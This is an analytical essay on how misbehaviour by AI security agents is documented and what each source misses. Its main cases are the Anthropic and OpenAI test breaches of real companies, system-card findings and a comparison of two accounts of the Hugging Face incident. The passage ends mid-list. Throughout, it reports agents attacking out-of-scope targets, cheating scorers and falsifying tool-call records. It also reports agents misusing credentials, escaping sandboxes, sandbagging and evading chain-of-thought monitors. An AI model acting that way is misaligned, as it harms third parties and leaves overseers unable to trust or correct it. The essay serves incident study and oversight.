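# How AI misbehaviour in security work is documented, and what each kind of source misses

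## What is being documented, and who documents it

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Security researchers use agents to look for weak points in computer systems, and AI developers have agents attack practice targets to measure what a model could do if an attacker used it. Some of these agents have attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise, cheated on their tests, or given a false account of what they did. The few people who see this first-hand each see a different part of it, and everyone else relies on what they write down.

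*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. The agent's task was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden string, but the company shared its name with a real web domain, and a set-up mistake had left the test machine connected to the internet. In four runs, the agent could not reach the simulated target, found the real company instead, broke in, and got as far as a database with several hundred rows of live data.

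Three parties could have noticed the attack at once, but nobody did. Anthropic had the record of every run, the company under attack had its own server logs, and the test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside firm. Anthropic began to search its records on 23 July 2026, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had detected nothing. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might well still not have found the case.

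### The terms

A transcript records the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results for a single run. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) prefer the activity log, which also covers the software around the model, such as its filters and the code that passes commands to its tools. The log can therefore show whether a safety filter was running, which the transcript may not.

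The chain of thought is the part of the transcript in which the model reasons in writing before it acts. It is often the only direct evidence of why an agent did something, but it is weak evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, the written reasoning does not always match the process that produces the action.

In a capture-the-flag task, like the one in the Opus 4.7 case, the solver must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, by any method that works. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. Cyber classifiers are filters that block dangerous security requests in released models. Testers often switch them off, since a filter that blocks the work would hide what the model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disabled the classifiers and allowed internet access in the tests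 covered by its *Incident Report*, which describes such choices as common practice. As a result, some of the best-documented misbehaviour comes from models in a configuration that ordinary customers cannot buy.

### Misuse, misbehaviour and capability

Press coverage and some primary documents conflate misuse, misbehaviour and capability. Misuse is harm an AI system does because a person directed it to. Misbehaviour is when the system acts outside what its operator authorised, or gives a false account of what it did. Capability is what the system can do when asked.

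The AI framework ARTEX shows how easily misuse and misbehaviour can be confused. It is built for penetration testing, or breaking into a system with the owner's consent to find its weak points. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), the security vendor CrowdStrike has described a China-linked group using ARTEX agents, which is misuse. In November 2026 WorkOS, a company that supplies infrastructure to software developers, announced that an ARTEX agent had pulled customer records out of an internal sales tool. A researcher had come forward to say that the agent had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and that nobody had meant it to touch WorkOS, which would make the incident misbehaviour.

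Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reported that WorkOS and an outside forensics firm checked the researcher's technical evidence and confirmed that the AI agent had carried out the intrusion. Nobody has published how the agent escaped its test environment. The intrusion counts as misbehaviour only if the operator did not intend it, and the public has little evidence of that beyond the operator's word. WorkOS would have seen much the same unusual volume of queries against a sales database whether or not the operator intended the intrusion.

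Capability is easier to separate from misbehaviour, at least in principle. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke through a simulated company network in which AISI had planted no route for an attacker to find. The models did what the testers had asked, on a target built for the purpose. The result bears on how much damage an agent could do if it left its scope, but not on whether it would leave.

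Misbehaviour is harder to distinguish from a botched test. In the Claude cases, Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where to look for the flag. AISI had not told its agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributes the breaches in his firm's tests to human error in the configuration, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He may be right about the cause, but these cases still count as misbehaviour under the definition above, because no operator had authorised an attack on a real company, whatever the prompt left out. The definition does not require bad intent by the model, and it does not settle how much blame belongs to the people who built the test.

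### What the agents do wrong

The kind of misbehaviour that makes news is acting outside the authorised scope. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, it found a total of 19 out-of-scope actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet.

In the most serious of those actions, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's human maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

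Cheating the scorer means getting a passing mark from the grading program without doing the task. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the Hugging Face incident to this kind of cheating, concluding that the agents attacked the company mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Less dramatic forms are also common. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, judged more than 100 solutions in its own capability tests to be cheating, though not all of those tests concerned security.

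An agent can also invent or overstate its findings, for example by reporting a vulnerability that does not exist or a check it never ran.

These kinds overlap. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, again not only from security work, and scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection). METR found elements of both in 25 of them. The kinds differ, however, in who can catch them. An agent that attacks a stranger leaves traces on the stranger's machines, but one that fools a scorer or makes up a vulnerability may leave no trace outside the test or the customer's project, so only someone who reads the transcript or repeats the work will find out. Any public record that depends on victims will therefore overrepresent intrusions relative to agents' false reports.

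### From event to public record

An incident reaches the public record only if someone logs the run, notices what happened, judges that it matters, and clears it for publication. A case can be lost at any of these steps.

Developers keep limited logs of how their models are used. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they store nothing by default. If an agent misbehaves while working for one of these customers, the developer may have no logs to search.

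The best-known cases nearly went unnoticed. AISI caught its agents because general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. It had no monitoring of the test itself. According to Anthropic's later assessment of its incidents, its first search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth breach, which dated from January. The number of known cases therefore depends partly on how hard people look. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, lists this among the biases in AI companies' own disclosures, because the figures vary with how much a company invests in detection.

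Judging that a case matters is less visible than the other steps because it usually happens inside one organisation and isn't announced. METR is unusually open about it. From roughly 100 cheating solutions, it chose 18 incidents for its public list, picking those its staff found most interesting in what it calls a quick and ad hoc review. This is a sensible way to collect instructive examples, but the list can't be used to estimate how often such incidents occur.

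Someone also has to agree to publish the evidence. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its agents had attacked. Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face incident from inside OpenAI's offices, under terms that allowed OpenAI to remove almost any non-public information from their text. They state that, except where they flag it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathers cases from posts on X, notes that confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts, and that many people who run into odd behaviour never report it. The EU, California and New York have passed rules that require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that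 none of these rules requires anyone to make the reports public.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps after the event keeps half of the cases that reach it, so that one case in sixteen becomes public. If one developer then improves its monitoring until it notices every case, its published total doubles even though its agents behave as before. A reader who compared the two totals would wrongly conclude that the agents had become worse.

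Public incident databases are even further removed from the original source. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose entry on the Claude breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, is a machine-written summary of press coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' financial filings, warns that such databases miss whatever the media did not cover and give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. The databases are useful as an index but provide very little independent confirmation, since an entry like the OECD's traces back through a news story to the developer's own announcement.

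### What each source can see

Five kinds of document supply nearly all the evidence. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, reports the developer's tests of the model's capability and safety. An incident report is an account of a single event by an organisation involved in it. Evaluators' reports cover tests that they ran or investigated. A threat-intelligence report, from an AI company or a security vendor, describes attackers it has observed and the tools they used. The fifth kind is accounts from practitioners who use agents in their work and from organisations that agents have hit. The table shows what the writers of each kind can normally see, which is often far more than they publish.

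| Source | Full transcripts | Number of runs | Model's settings | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Yes, for the developer's own tests | Yes | Yes, including training and safeguards | Little: most tests use simulated targets |
| Developer's incident report | Yes, if the logs survive | Yes, for the runs it searched | Yes, though an outside partner may control part of the set-up | In part; the rest is on the victims' machines |
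| Evaluator's report | Yes for its own tests; otherwise what the developer shares | Yes for its own tests | What it set itself; training only if the developer explains it | In part, after contact with those affected |
| Threat-intelligence report | An AI company sees sessions on its own service; a security vendor usually sees only traces | No: only the activity it detected | Seldom complete, since the attacker chose the set-up | Often, where the vendor works with victims |
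| Practitioner's or affected party's account | A practitioner may have the session; a victim has only its own logs | A practitioner knows their own runs; a victim does not | A practitioner knows the prompt and tools; a victim knows neither | Yes, at first hand |

No row is complete, even for the parties closest to the incident. The developer has the fullest view of the agent but a poor view of the damage, which the victim knows best despite seeing little of the agent.

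There is a serious argument for relying on each kind of source. The argument for system cards is that only the developer can search all of its runs, including those of models it has not released. Of the 44 cases in METR's list, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards. But the developer is reporting on its own product, and the argument for independent evaluators is that they can get close to the same evidence without the same stake in the answer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with the raw chains of thought. Defenders of threat-intelligence reports can reply that system cards and independent evaluations mostly describe laboratory conditions, whereas an analyst who tracks real attackers sees AI systems at work on real targets. The people who use the agents, or are harmed by them, can claim to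 know how an agent behaves on an ordinary working day and what damage it does when it goes wrong, which the others mostly have to infer.

These positions conflict over which cases become public and who gains when they do. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that, after the incidents of summer 2026, some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were a stunt to advertise how powerful the new models were. The positions also conflict over how often misbehaviour happens. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm, and for security agents hardly anyone outside the developers can separate these factors.

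The remaining dispute is over what anyone can conclude without the transcripts. In July Anthropic wrote that its agents had attacked real systems because the agents thought those systems were part of the simulation. After studying the same transcripts more closely, Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away good evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. Readers could not have caught this mistake from the July post alone.

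## The case for developers' system cards

Anthropic could correct its July mistake because it had kept the transcripts and could restart its models from any point in them. Developers would defend system cards by pointing to this kind of access. Only the developer has the runs of its unreleased models, the record of how a model was trained, and months of transcripts from staff who used it in their own work.

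Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much material a developer can examine. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went on general release with extra filters on security and biology work, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with the relevant filters lifted. To assess the model's conduct, Anthropic's researchers inspected "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts by hand, generated tens or hundreds of thousands more in targeted tests, and used software to screen a significant fraction of the transcripts from training. An outside team with a few weeks' access could not repeat this work.

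Developers can also point out that they publish embarrassing findings about their own models. The Mythos 5 card describes one case in which the model tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review, and another in which it concluded that it had found a security issue from a test it never ran. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on launch day, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Made-up test results give customers no reason to buy an agent, although other alarming findings can double as advertising for a powerful model.

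### How a finding gets into a card

Many of the numbers on conduct in the Mythos 5 card come from an automated audit. Anthropic drew up about 1,450 scenarios and had two AI models, one of them Mythos 5 itself, investigate each one, for a total of about 2,900 sessions. The investigator sets up a situation, plays the user, and tries to draw out bad behaviour. It either invents the output of the tools or connects the model being tested to a real but isolated computer. Another model then scores the session from 1 to 10 on several dozen measures, such as reckless use of tools or false claims to have finished a task. It scores nearly every session on every measure, even where the measure is unlikely to apply, so the averages depend heavily on which scenarios Anthropic chose. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A customer could not work out from an average recklessness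 score of 1.5 how often the agent will be reckless.

Anthropic uses software to review most of its internal traffic after the fact, including both staff work and test runs, and flag suspicious conduct. Staff and outside pilot users also report what they notice. For Mythos 5, these reports included rare cases in which the model treated a risky action as approved when no user had approved it. Older Claude models summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts, and researchers reviewed the summaries.

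Security benchmarks mostly measure capability or resistance to misuse, rather than the model's own misbehaviour. Tests such as ExploitBench and CyberGym report how often the model succeeds in finding and exploiting flaws. Another test counts how often it refuses 61 malicious coding requests (90.25% of the time for Mythos 5, against 95.24% for the earlier Opus 4.8). If an agent attacks a stranger's system during a capability test, the score will not show it, so somebody has to read the transcript.

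Outside testers supply the rest of the evidence. AISI and Anthropic both inserted misconduct into the model's transcript as though the model had committed it, and found that Mythos 5 was more likely than other recent Claude models to continue it.

Developers report a finding as a number when they have a repeatable test or a monitor that counts it. It usually stays an anecdote when someone has spotted it in a transcript and there is no meaningful total to divide it by. The reasons for leaving a finding out are harder to see, but the Mythos 5 card contains unusually good evidence of them. Shortly before publication, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked it to check the draft for misrepresentations and omissions. The card reprints the prompt, in which Anthropic explained that it did not want to publish commercially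 sensitive information, draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or make claims it could not yet support.

The resulting review called the draft fair, with some reservations. The draft covered the released model and left out some problems that Anthropic had fixed during development, and commercial sensitivity had limited the detail in a few places. It also did not describe the decisions behind some regressions that Anthropic had expected in exchange for improvements elsewhere. Anthropic thought the review broadly reasonable, if a little too warm. The review was not an independent audit, since the model was reporting on its own maker, but its reservation about the undescribed decisions turned out to matter.

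Other developers publish less. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. He complained that both companies described tests they had learned a lot from but withheld the results.

### What the cards have reported

OpenAI's system card for its o1 models, published in September 2024, describes an early example from a capture-the-flag task. A fault in the set-up had kept the target from starting, making the task impossible as designed. The model looked around the test network, found a second mistake in the set-up, and used it to start a fresh copy of the target that printed the flag. The incident was documented because someone looked at how the model had passed a capability test. OpenAI judged the behaviour benign but saw it as an example of what theorists had long predicted, that an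 agent whose goal is blocked acquires more access and uses it to reach the goal another way. The card doesn't give a rate for such behaviour, and a single case isn't enough to estimate one.

By 2026 the anecdotes had become more serious. Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model to date. According to *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card*, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to escape from a secured test computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model reached the wider internet and sent the message. According to hugobowne's summary of the card in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, it then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. The escape showed what the model could do, and only the posting counts as misbehaviour, because the test called for the escape.

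The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage describing a general pattern in which the model took excessive measures to finish a difficult task and, rarely, seemed to hide that it had done so. Anthropic calls the excessive measures recklessness, which Futurism reports it defines as ignoring explicit or common-sense safety constraints. Earlier versions of the model took a disallowed action and tried to cover it up in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, according to the card as cited by hugobowne.

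*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the security and technology think tank IST, points out that nearly all the severe cases came from earlier internal versions of the model. Anthropic described the final model as "greatly improved" but did not claim that the behaviour had gone. A rate for the earlier versions does not apply to the released model. But nobody outside the company could have reported on those earlier versions. IST also highlights a training episode in which the model worked out internally how to hide its actions from a grader and left this out of its written reasoning. Finding this requires both the transcript and tools that read the model's internal activity.

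The Mythos 5 card is more systematic. Monitoring software found the model getting round a restriction to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In one case, the model bypassed a network filter after noting in its reasoning that this could count as evading the security controls. The rate was also below 0.01% for cases in which the model read more permission into its instructions than they contained, and for security-relevant fabrications. In one fabrication, the model claimed to have checked a software package against its published fingerprint, which it had never found.

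In fewer than 0.001% of completions, the model wrote workaround scripts that deleted themselves afterwards. Anthropic found no case in which the model hid such a script from the user, and in the example it published, the model had described the script openly. In a worse case, from the automated audit, the model found that a tool was blocked for security reasons, located another employee's credentials, called their use "ethically questionable" in its reasoning, and used them anyway.

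These details are useful, and no outsider could have collected them, but the percentages are hard to interpret. Anthropic does not give the number of completions next to them. If there were ten million, a rate just under 0.01% would mean nearly a thousand cases. A long agent run also contains many completions, so the share of runs with a problem could be much higher than the share of completions with one.

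OpenAI reported less about GPT-6 Astra in its safety overview of September 2026, which summarises a longer card. The overview has no anecdotes of misconduct. OpenAI says Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. The overview does not give the number of flags for either model, so readers can't tell how often either was flagged.

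OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. Transformer quotes OpenAI's conclusion that this control "reduces the trustworthiness of CoT for detecting model alignment".

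This makes the good news about the flags less certain, because if the flags depend partly on what a model writes about its intentions, a model that writes less about them will draw fewer flags without behaving any better. The overview does not explain how OpenAI produced the flags, so its readers cannot rule this out. *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside analysis on the forum LessWrong, doubts that some of the apparently better behaviour is good news. However, OpenAI says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text.

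### What the Mythos 5 card missed

In September 2026, after its agents had broken into real systems, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It had never tested its agents in a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within scope.

The June card had described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview, and ahead of every other earlier Claude model. At launch, Anthropic called the model's level of misaligned behaviour low. After the incidents, Anthropic built the missing test with the same kind of audit tool it uses for its cards. In one scenario, a new capture-the-flag exercise, the only solution lies outside the stated scope. In a second, the agent gets an ordinary coding job that it cannot finish without probing or breaking its sandbox's boundary.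 The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag scenario | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about twice as often as Opus 4.8 (82% against 39%) and three times as often as Sonnet 4.6, although the June card had rated Mythos 5 well below Sonnet 4.6 for reckless use of tools. The absolute figures are probably too high, because the investigator was trying to provoke harmful actions, and models that decided they were in a simulation were right. Anthropic is cautious even about the exact order of the models, and its summary doesn't quite match its data. The summary calls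 Mythos 5 the most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but the chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher. Still, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is hard to reconcile with a card that rated them roughly level.

The card did identify the right kinds of misbehaviour. The habits it listed from training included using narrow arguments to get around an explicit constraint, and it reported a somewhat higher rate of reckless actions than for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the incidents were more severe cases of failures it already knew about. But before investigating them, it had not closely tracked biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, and a card can offer at most anecdotes about a behaviour that nobody measures.

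A related weakness is that the monitoring percentages, such as "less than 0.01%", count only what the monitoring software can recognise. Anthropic later ran an offline monitor over the worst of the Mythos 5 transcripts, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitor. With the written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. This monitor is described in a risk report of August 2026 and may differ from the one used for the June card.

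Anthropic also disclosed that it had chosen between two versions of Mythos 5, a decision the card had left out. Only the first version practised on tasks designed to teach it where to stop, such as an impossible task that rewarded only accepting failure. The second did slightly worse in Anthropic's tests, within the normal variation between training runs, but staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. In September, Anthropic called removing those tasks a mistake. When it gave a half-trained copy of the model more such tasks, the copy's median score for biased reasoning was 2 on the ten-point scale, compared with 4 for the released model.

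This may well be one of the decisions behind the expected regressions mentioned in the Claude review. Readers of the card could learn that Anthropic had made a tradeoff, but not that it involved training the model to give up on a task. The episode also supports the case for developers' system cards, since only the company that trained Mythos 5 could have discovered this or run the comparison.

In its June card, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low. (It first wrote "low" in the card's summary and corrected the error two weeks later.) In its card for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low, because the incidents had left it less certain.

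### The developers' reply

The developers' best defence is that a card describes one model on the day of release, after a limited number of tests, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to predict everything the model will do in use. The next model also follows within months. Since the June card, Anthropic has published cards for versions 5.1 and 5.2 of the same pair, as its *Claude Fable 5.2* shows.

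However, all of Anthropic's incidents happened in security evaluations of a kind it regularly runs before a release. In 2024 OpenAI noticed its model's odd route to the flag and reported it in the system card. Anthropic, with far more transcripts and automatic tools to read them, did not look for such incidents until another company's disclosure prompted it to.

Another defence blames how people used the documents. The blogger onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*, argues that a document published on 24 July 2026 had already described the capability behind that month's incidents, but that nobody connected it to any decision about how to run the models. This is a fair point about capability, but knowing that a model can attack an open-source project does not tell us whether it will do so unasked, which the pre-release audits were supposed to establish.

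Developers can also say that outsiders check their work. In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Such a report is narrower than a system card and assesses whether a model acting on its own could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It also thought the public would not have learned much about the risk from the five redacted passages.

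METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* finds significant issues in the analysis behind the main conclusion, though none bad enough to overturn it. METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four central claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. METR suspected that the model could tell artificial test scenarios from real work. It had also seen minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. About six months later, Anthropic admitted that its auditing had missed something serious.

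The review therefore supports outside checking, but both it and the report it reviewed lacked evidence that Anthropic already held. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That statement was accurate because it concerned the released model, but an early version of the same model had carried out the January breach, which Anthropic's first search missed and which the company did not find until August.

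Finally, Anthropic has promised to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly, outside the system cards, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. This would deal with the snapshot problem, and the September assessment shows how much a developer can add after release. But that assessment followed break-ins that Anthropic had already disclosed. Under the new process, Anthropic would have to publish comparable findings without pressure from a victim or competitor, and it will still apply the criteria itself.

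## The case for independent evaluators

The obvious remedy is to have an outsider apply the criteria, since an outsider has less reason to leave out what makes the developer look bad. The Hugging Face incident is an unusually direct test of this argument because the developer, OpenAI, and a team of outsiders both published accounts of it on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's account is the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other is by Wijk and colleagues, a team of two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

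The two accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI commented on several drafts of the outside evaluators' report and used their work in its own. The evaluators did not see any of OpenAI's report before it was published.

### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives software with a particular flaw and must build a working attack that uses that flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Most of the agents relevant here ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. About one in twenty ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber classifiers switched off.

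Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve in the way the instructions required. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some discovered they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The notes grew into a message board. Two days later an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July agents used these credentials, along with flaws in the company's systems, to break into parts of its production infrastructure.

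By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, and said so publicly the next day.

### Where the two accounts differ

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 pages | 91 pages |
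| Agents' written reasoning | No quotations | Up to 30 verbatim extracts, plus paraphrases |
| Number of agents | No total | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
| Main motive | Finding solutions to the tasks | Learning how the scorer worked |
| Concealment | Attempts at tampering, none of which reached the logs its graders or monitors see | Falsified records in about 7% of transcripts |
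| Events before 26 June and after 13 July | Covered | Out of scope |

OpenAI never gives the number of agents involved, so a reader can't tell whether there were a dozen attackers or several thousand. It only charts how the share of agents on the message board varied with the amount of reasoning it allowed them. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, which sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% soon joined in, which is hard to reconcile with a few runs going astray.

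The accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and that they expected Hugging Face to host some of them. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were mainly looking for clues about the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would help them get round this check.

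OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to defeat a safeguard that did not exist, and OpenAI's report leaves this out.

The evidence on motive is less decisive than the outsiders' summary suggests. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model tag the motives that 100 agents expressed in their written reasoning during the busiest hour for joining the attack. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, but also an interest in task solutions or other agents' runs in 89. When it had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or runs for roughly 30%. They warn that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to check the tags carefully. OpenAI probably described a real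 motive that most of the agents shared but missed a more important one.

The agents' aim affects what a developer should do next. If they were trying to get the answers, the developer should guard the answers. If they were trying to fool an imagined examiner, it may help more to tell them how the marking works, or to stop setting tasks they can only pass by cheating.

The two reports seem to contradict each other on concealment. OpenAI acknowledges that its models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained tool-call records that the agents had falsified. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log, or OpenAI may not have observed the falsified records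 that the outsiders found. Neither report resolves this, and the outsiders' remit did not include checking OpenAI's claims.

The falsified records they found were small tests and easy to spot. They say they cannot rule out having missed others, because a more sophisticated falsification would be designed to be harder to detect. This is a problem for anyone who relies on transcripts, because readers normally trust the list of an agent's actions more than its written reasoning.

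The reports do agree that the agents wanted to fool automatic graders and showed little interest in fooling people. Wijk and colleagues describe some exceptions, such as agents that submitted malicious changes to Hugging Face's code with bland, misleading descriptions.

The two accounts also differ slightly on the exposed credentials. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two working ones on 10 July, while OpenAI says the agent found 14. Which number is right doesn't matter much, but the difference suggests that nobody reconciled the two texts, which is mildly reassuring about the outsiders' independence.

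### What only the outsiders reported

OpenAI calls the models "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the graders, but quotes none of that reasoning. Wijk and colleagues quote and paraphrase it at length, and this is the most valuable part of their report. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents often recognised, as this one did, that they were out of bounds. They sometimes raised ethical doubts, but these very rarely changed what they did.

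Some agents showed restraint. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another proposed to the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. An agent there vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. The agent that objected was apparently the same one that had found the exposed credentials and then devised the first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers. The limits these models had learned were patchy, and a reader who saw only a list of the agents' actions would not know those limits existed.

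Wijk and colleagues also searched all their transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what was going on. They found between three and six, and none of them told anyone. One agent reasoned that reporting the exposed credentials was not its task.

OpenAI mentions that the agents developed a way to categorise messages and resolve conflicts, but the outside report shows how extensively they organised themselves. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the rest, occasionally under pressure from others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. They are less sure how much of the coordination served the agents' aims and how much was a distraction.

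Their account of how the attack ended is also new. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. OpenAI's incident responders are very unlikely to have done it on purpose, since they did not link their agents to the attack on Hugging Face until eight days later. The attack had therefore lost much of its force before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, and neither report explains why.

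### What only OpenAI could report

OpenAI explains better than the outside evaluators where the behaviour came from. It traces the first improvised message board to a training run in May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. When OpenAI reviewed the model's training, it found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common, and that the training process had rewarded some of it.

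OpenAI also has results from many other runs of the benchmark. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This is much stronger evidence for the role of impossible tasks than the outsiders could gather from the transcripts of agents that had already found the board.

The most damaging fact in either report also comes from OpenAI. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A company determined to hide its failures would have left this out, and the outsiders could not have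 reported it because their scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident.

OpenAI's account also covers events after 13 July. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, came across material that the earlier agents had left behind. They used it to regain administrator access to the package service, then got further into OpenAI's own infrastructure. These events could help show how far the behaviour depended on one unusual prototype, but Wijk and colleagues could not examine them.

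They also could not examine OpenAI's most reassuring claims. OpenAI says that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses in its products, and that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both claims may be true, but OpenAI describes the first result as preliminary, attributes it to ChatGPT's settings in one place and Codex's in another, and does not name the model it tested. It had stopped all use of the main research model by 25 July, so the test may well have used a different one. Customers have more reason to care about these claims than about anything else in the report, but their only evidence for them is OpenAI's own account.

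### The terms of access

OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did
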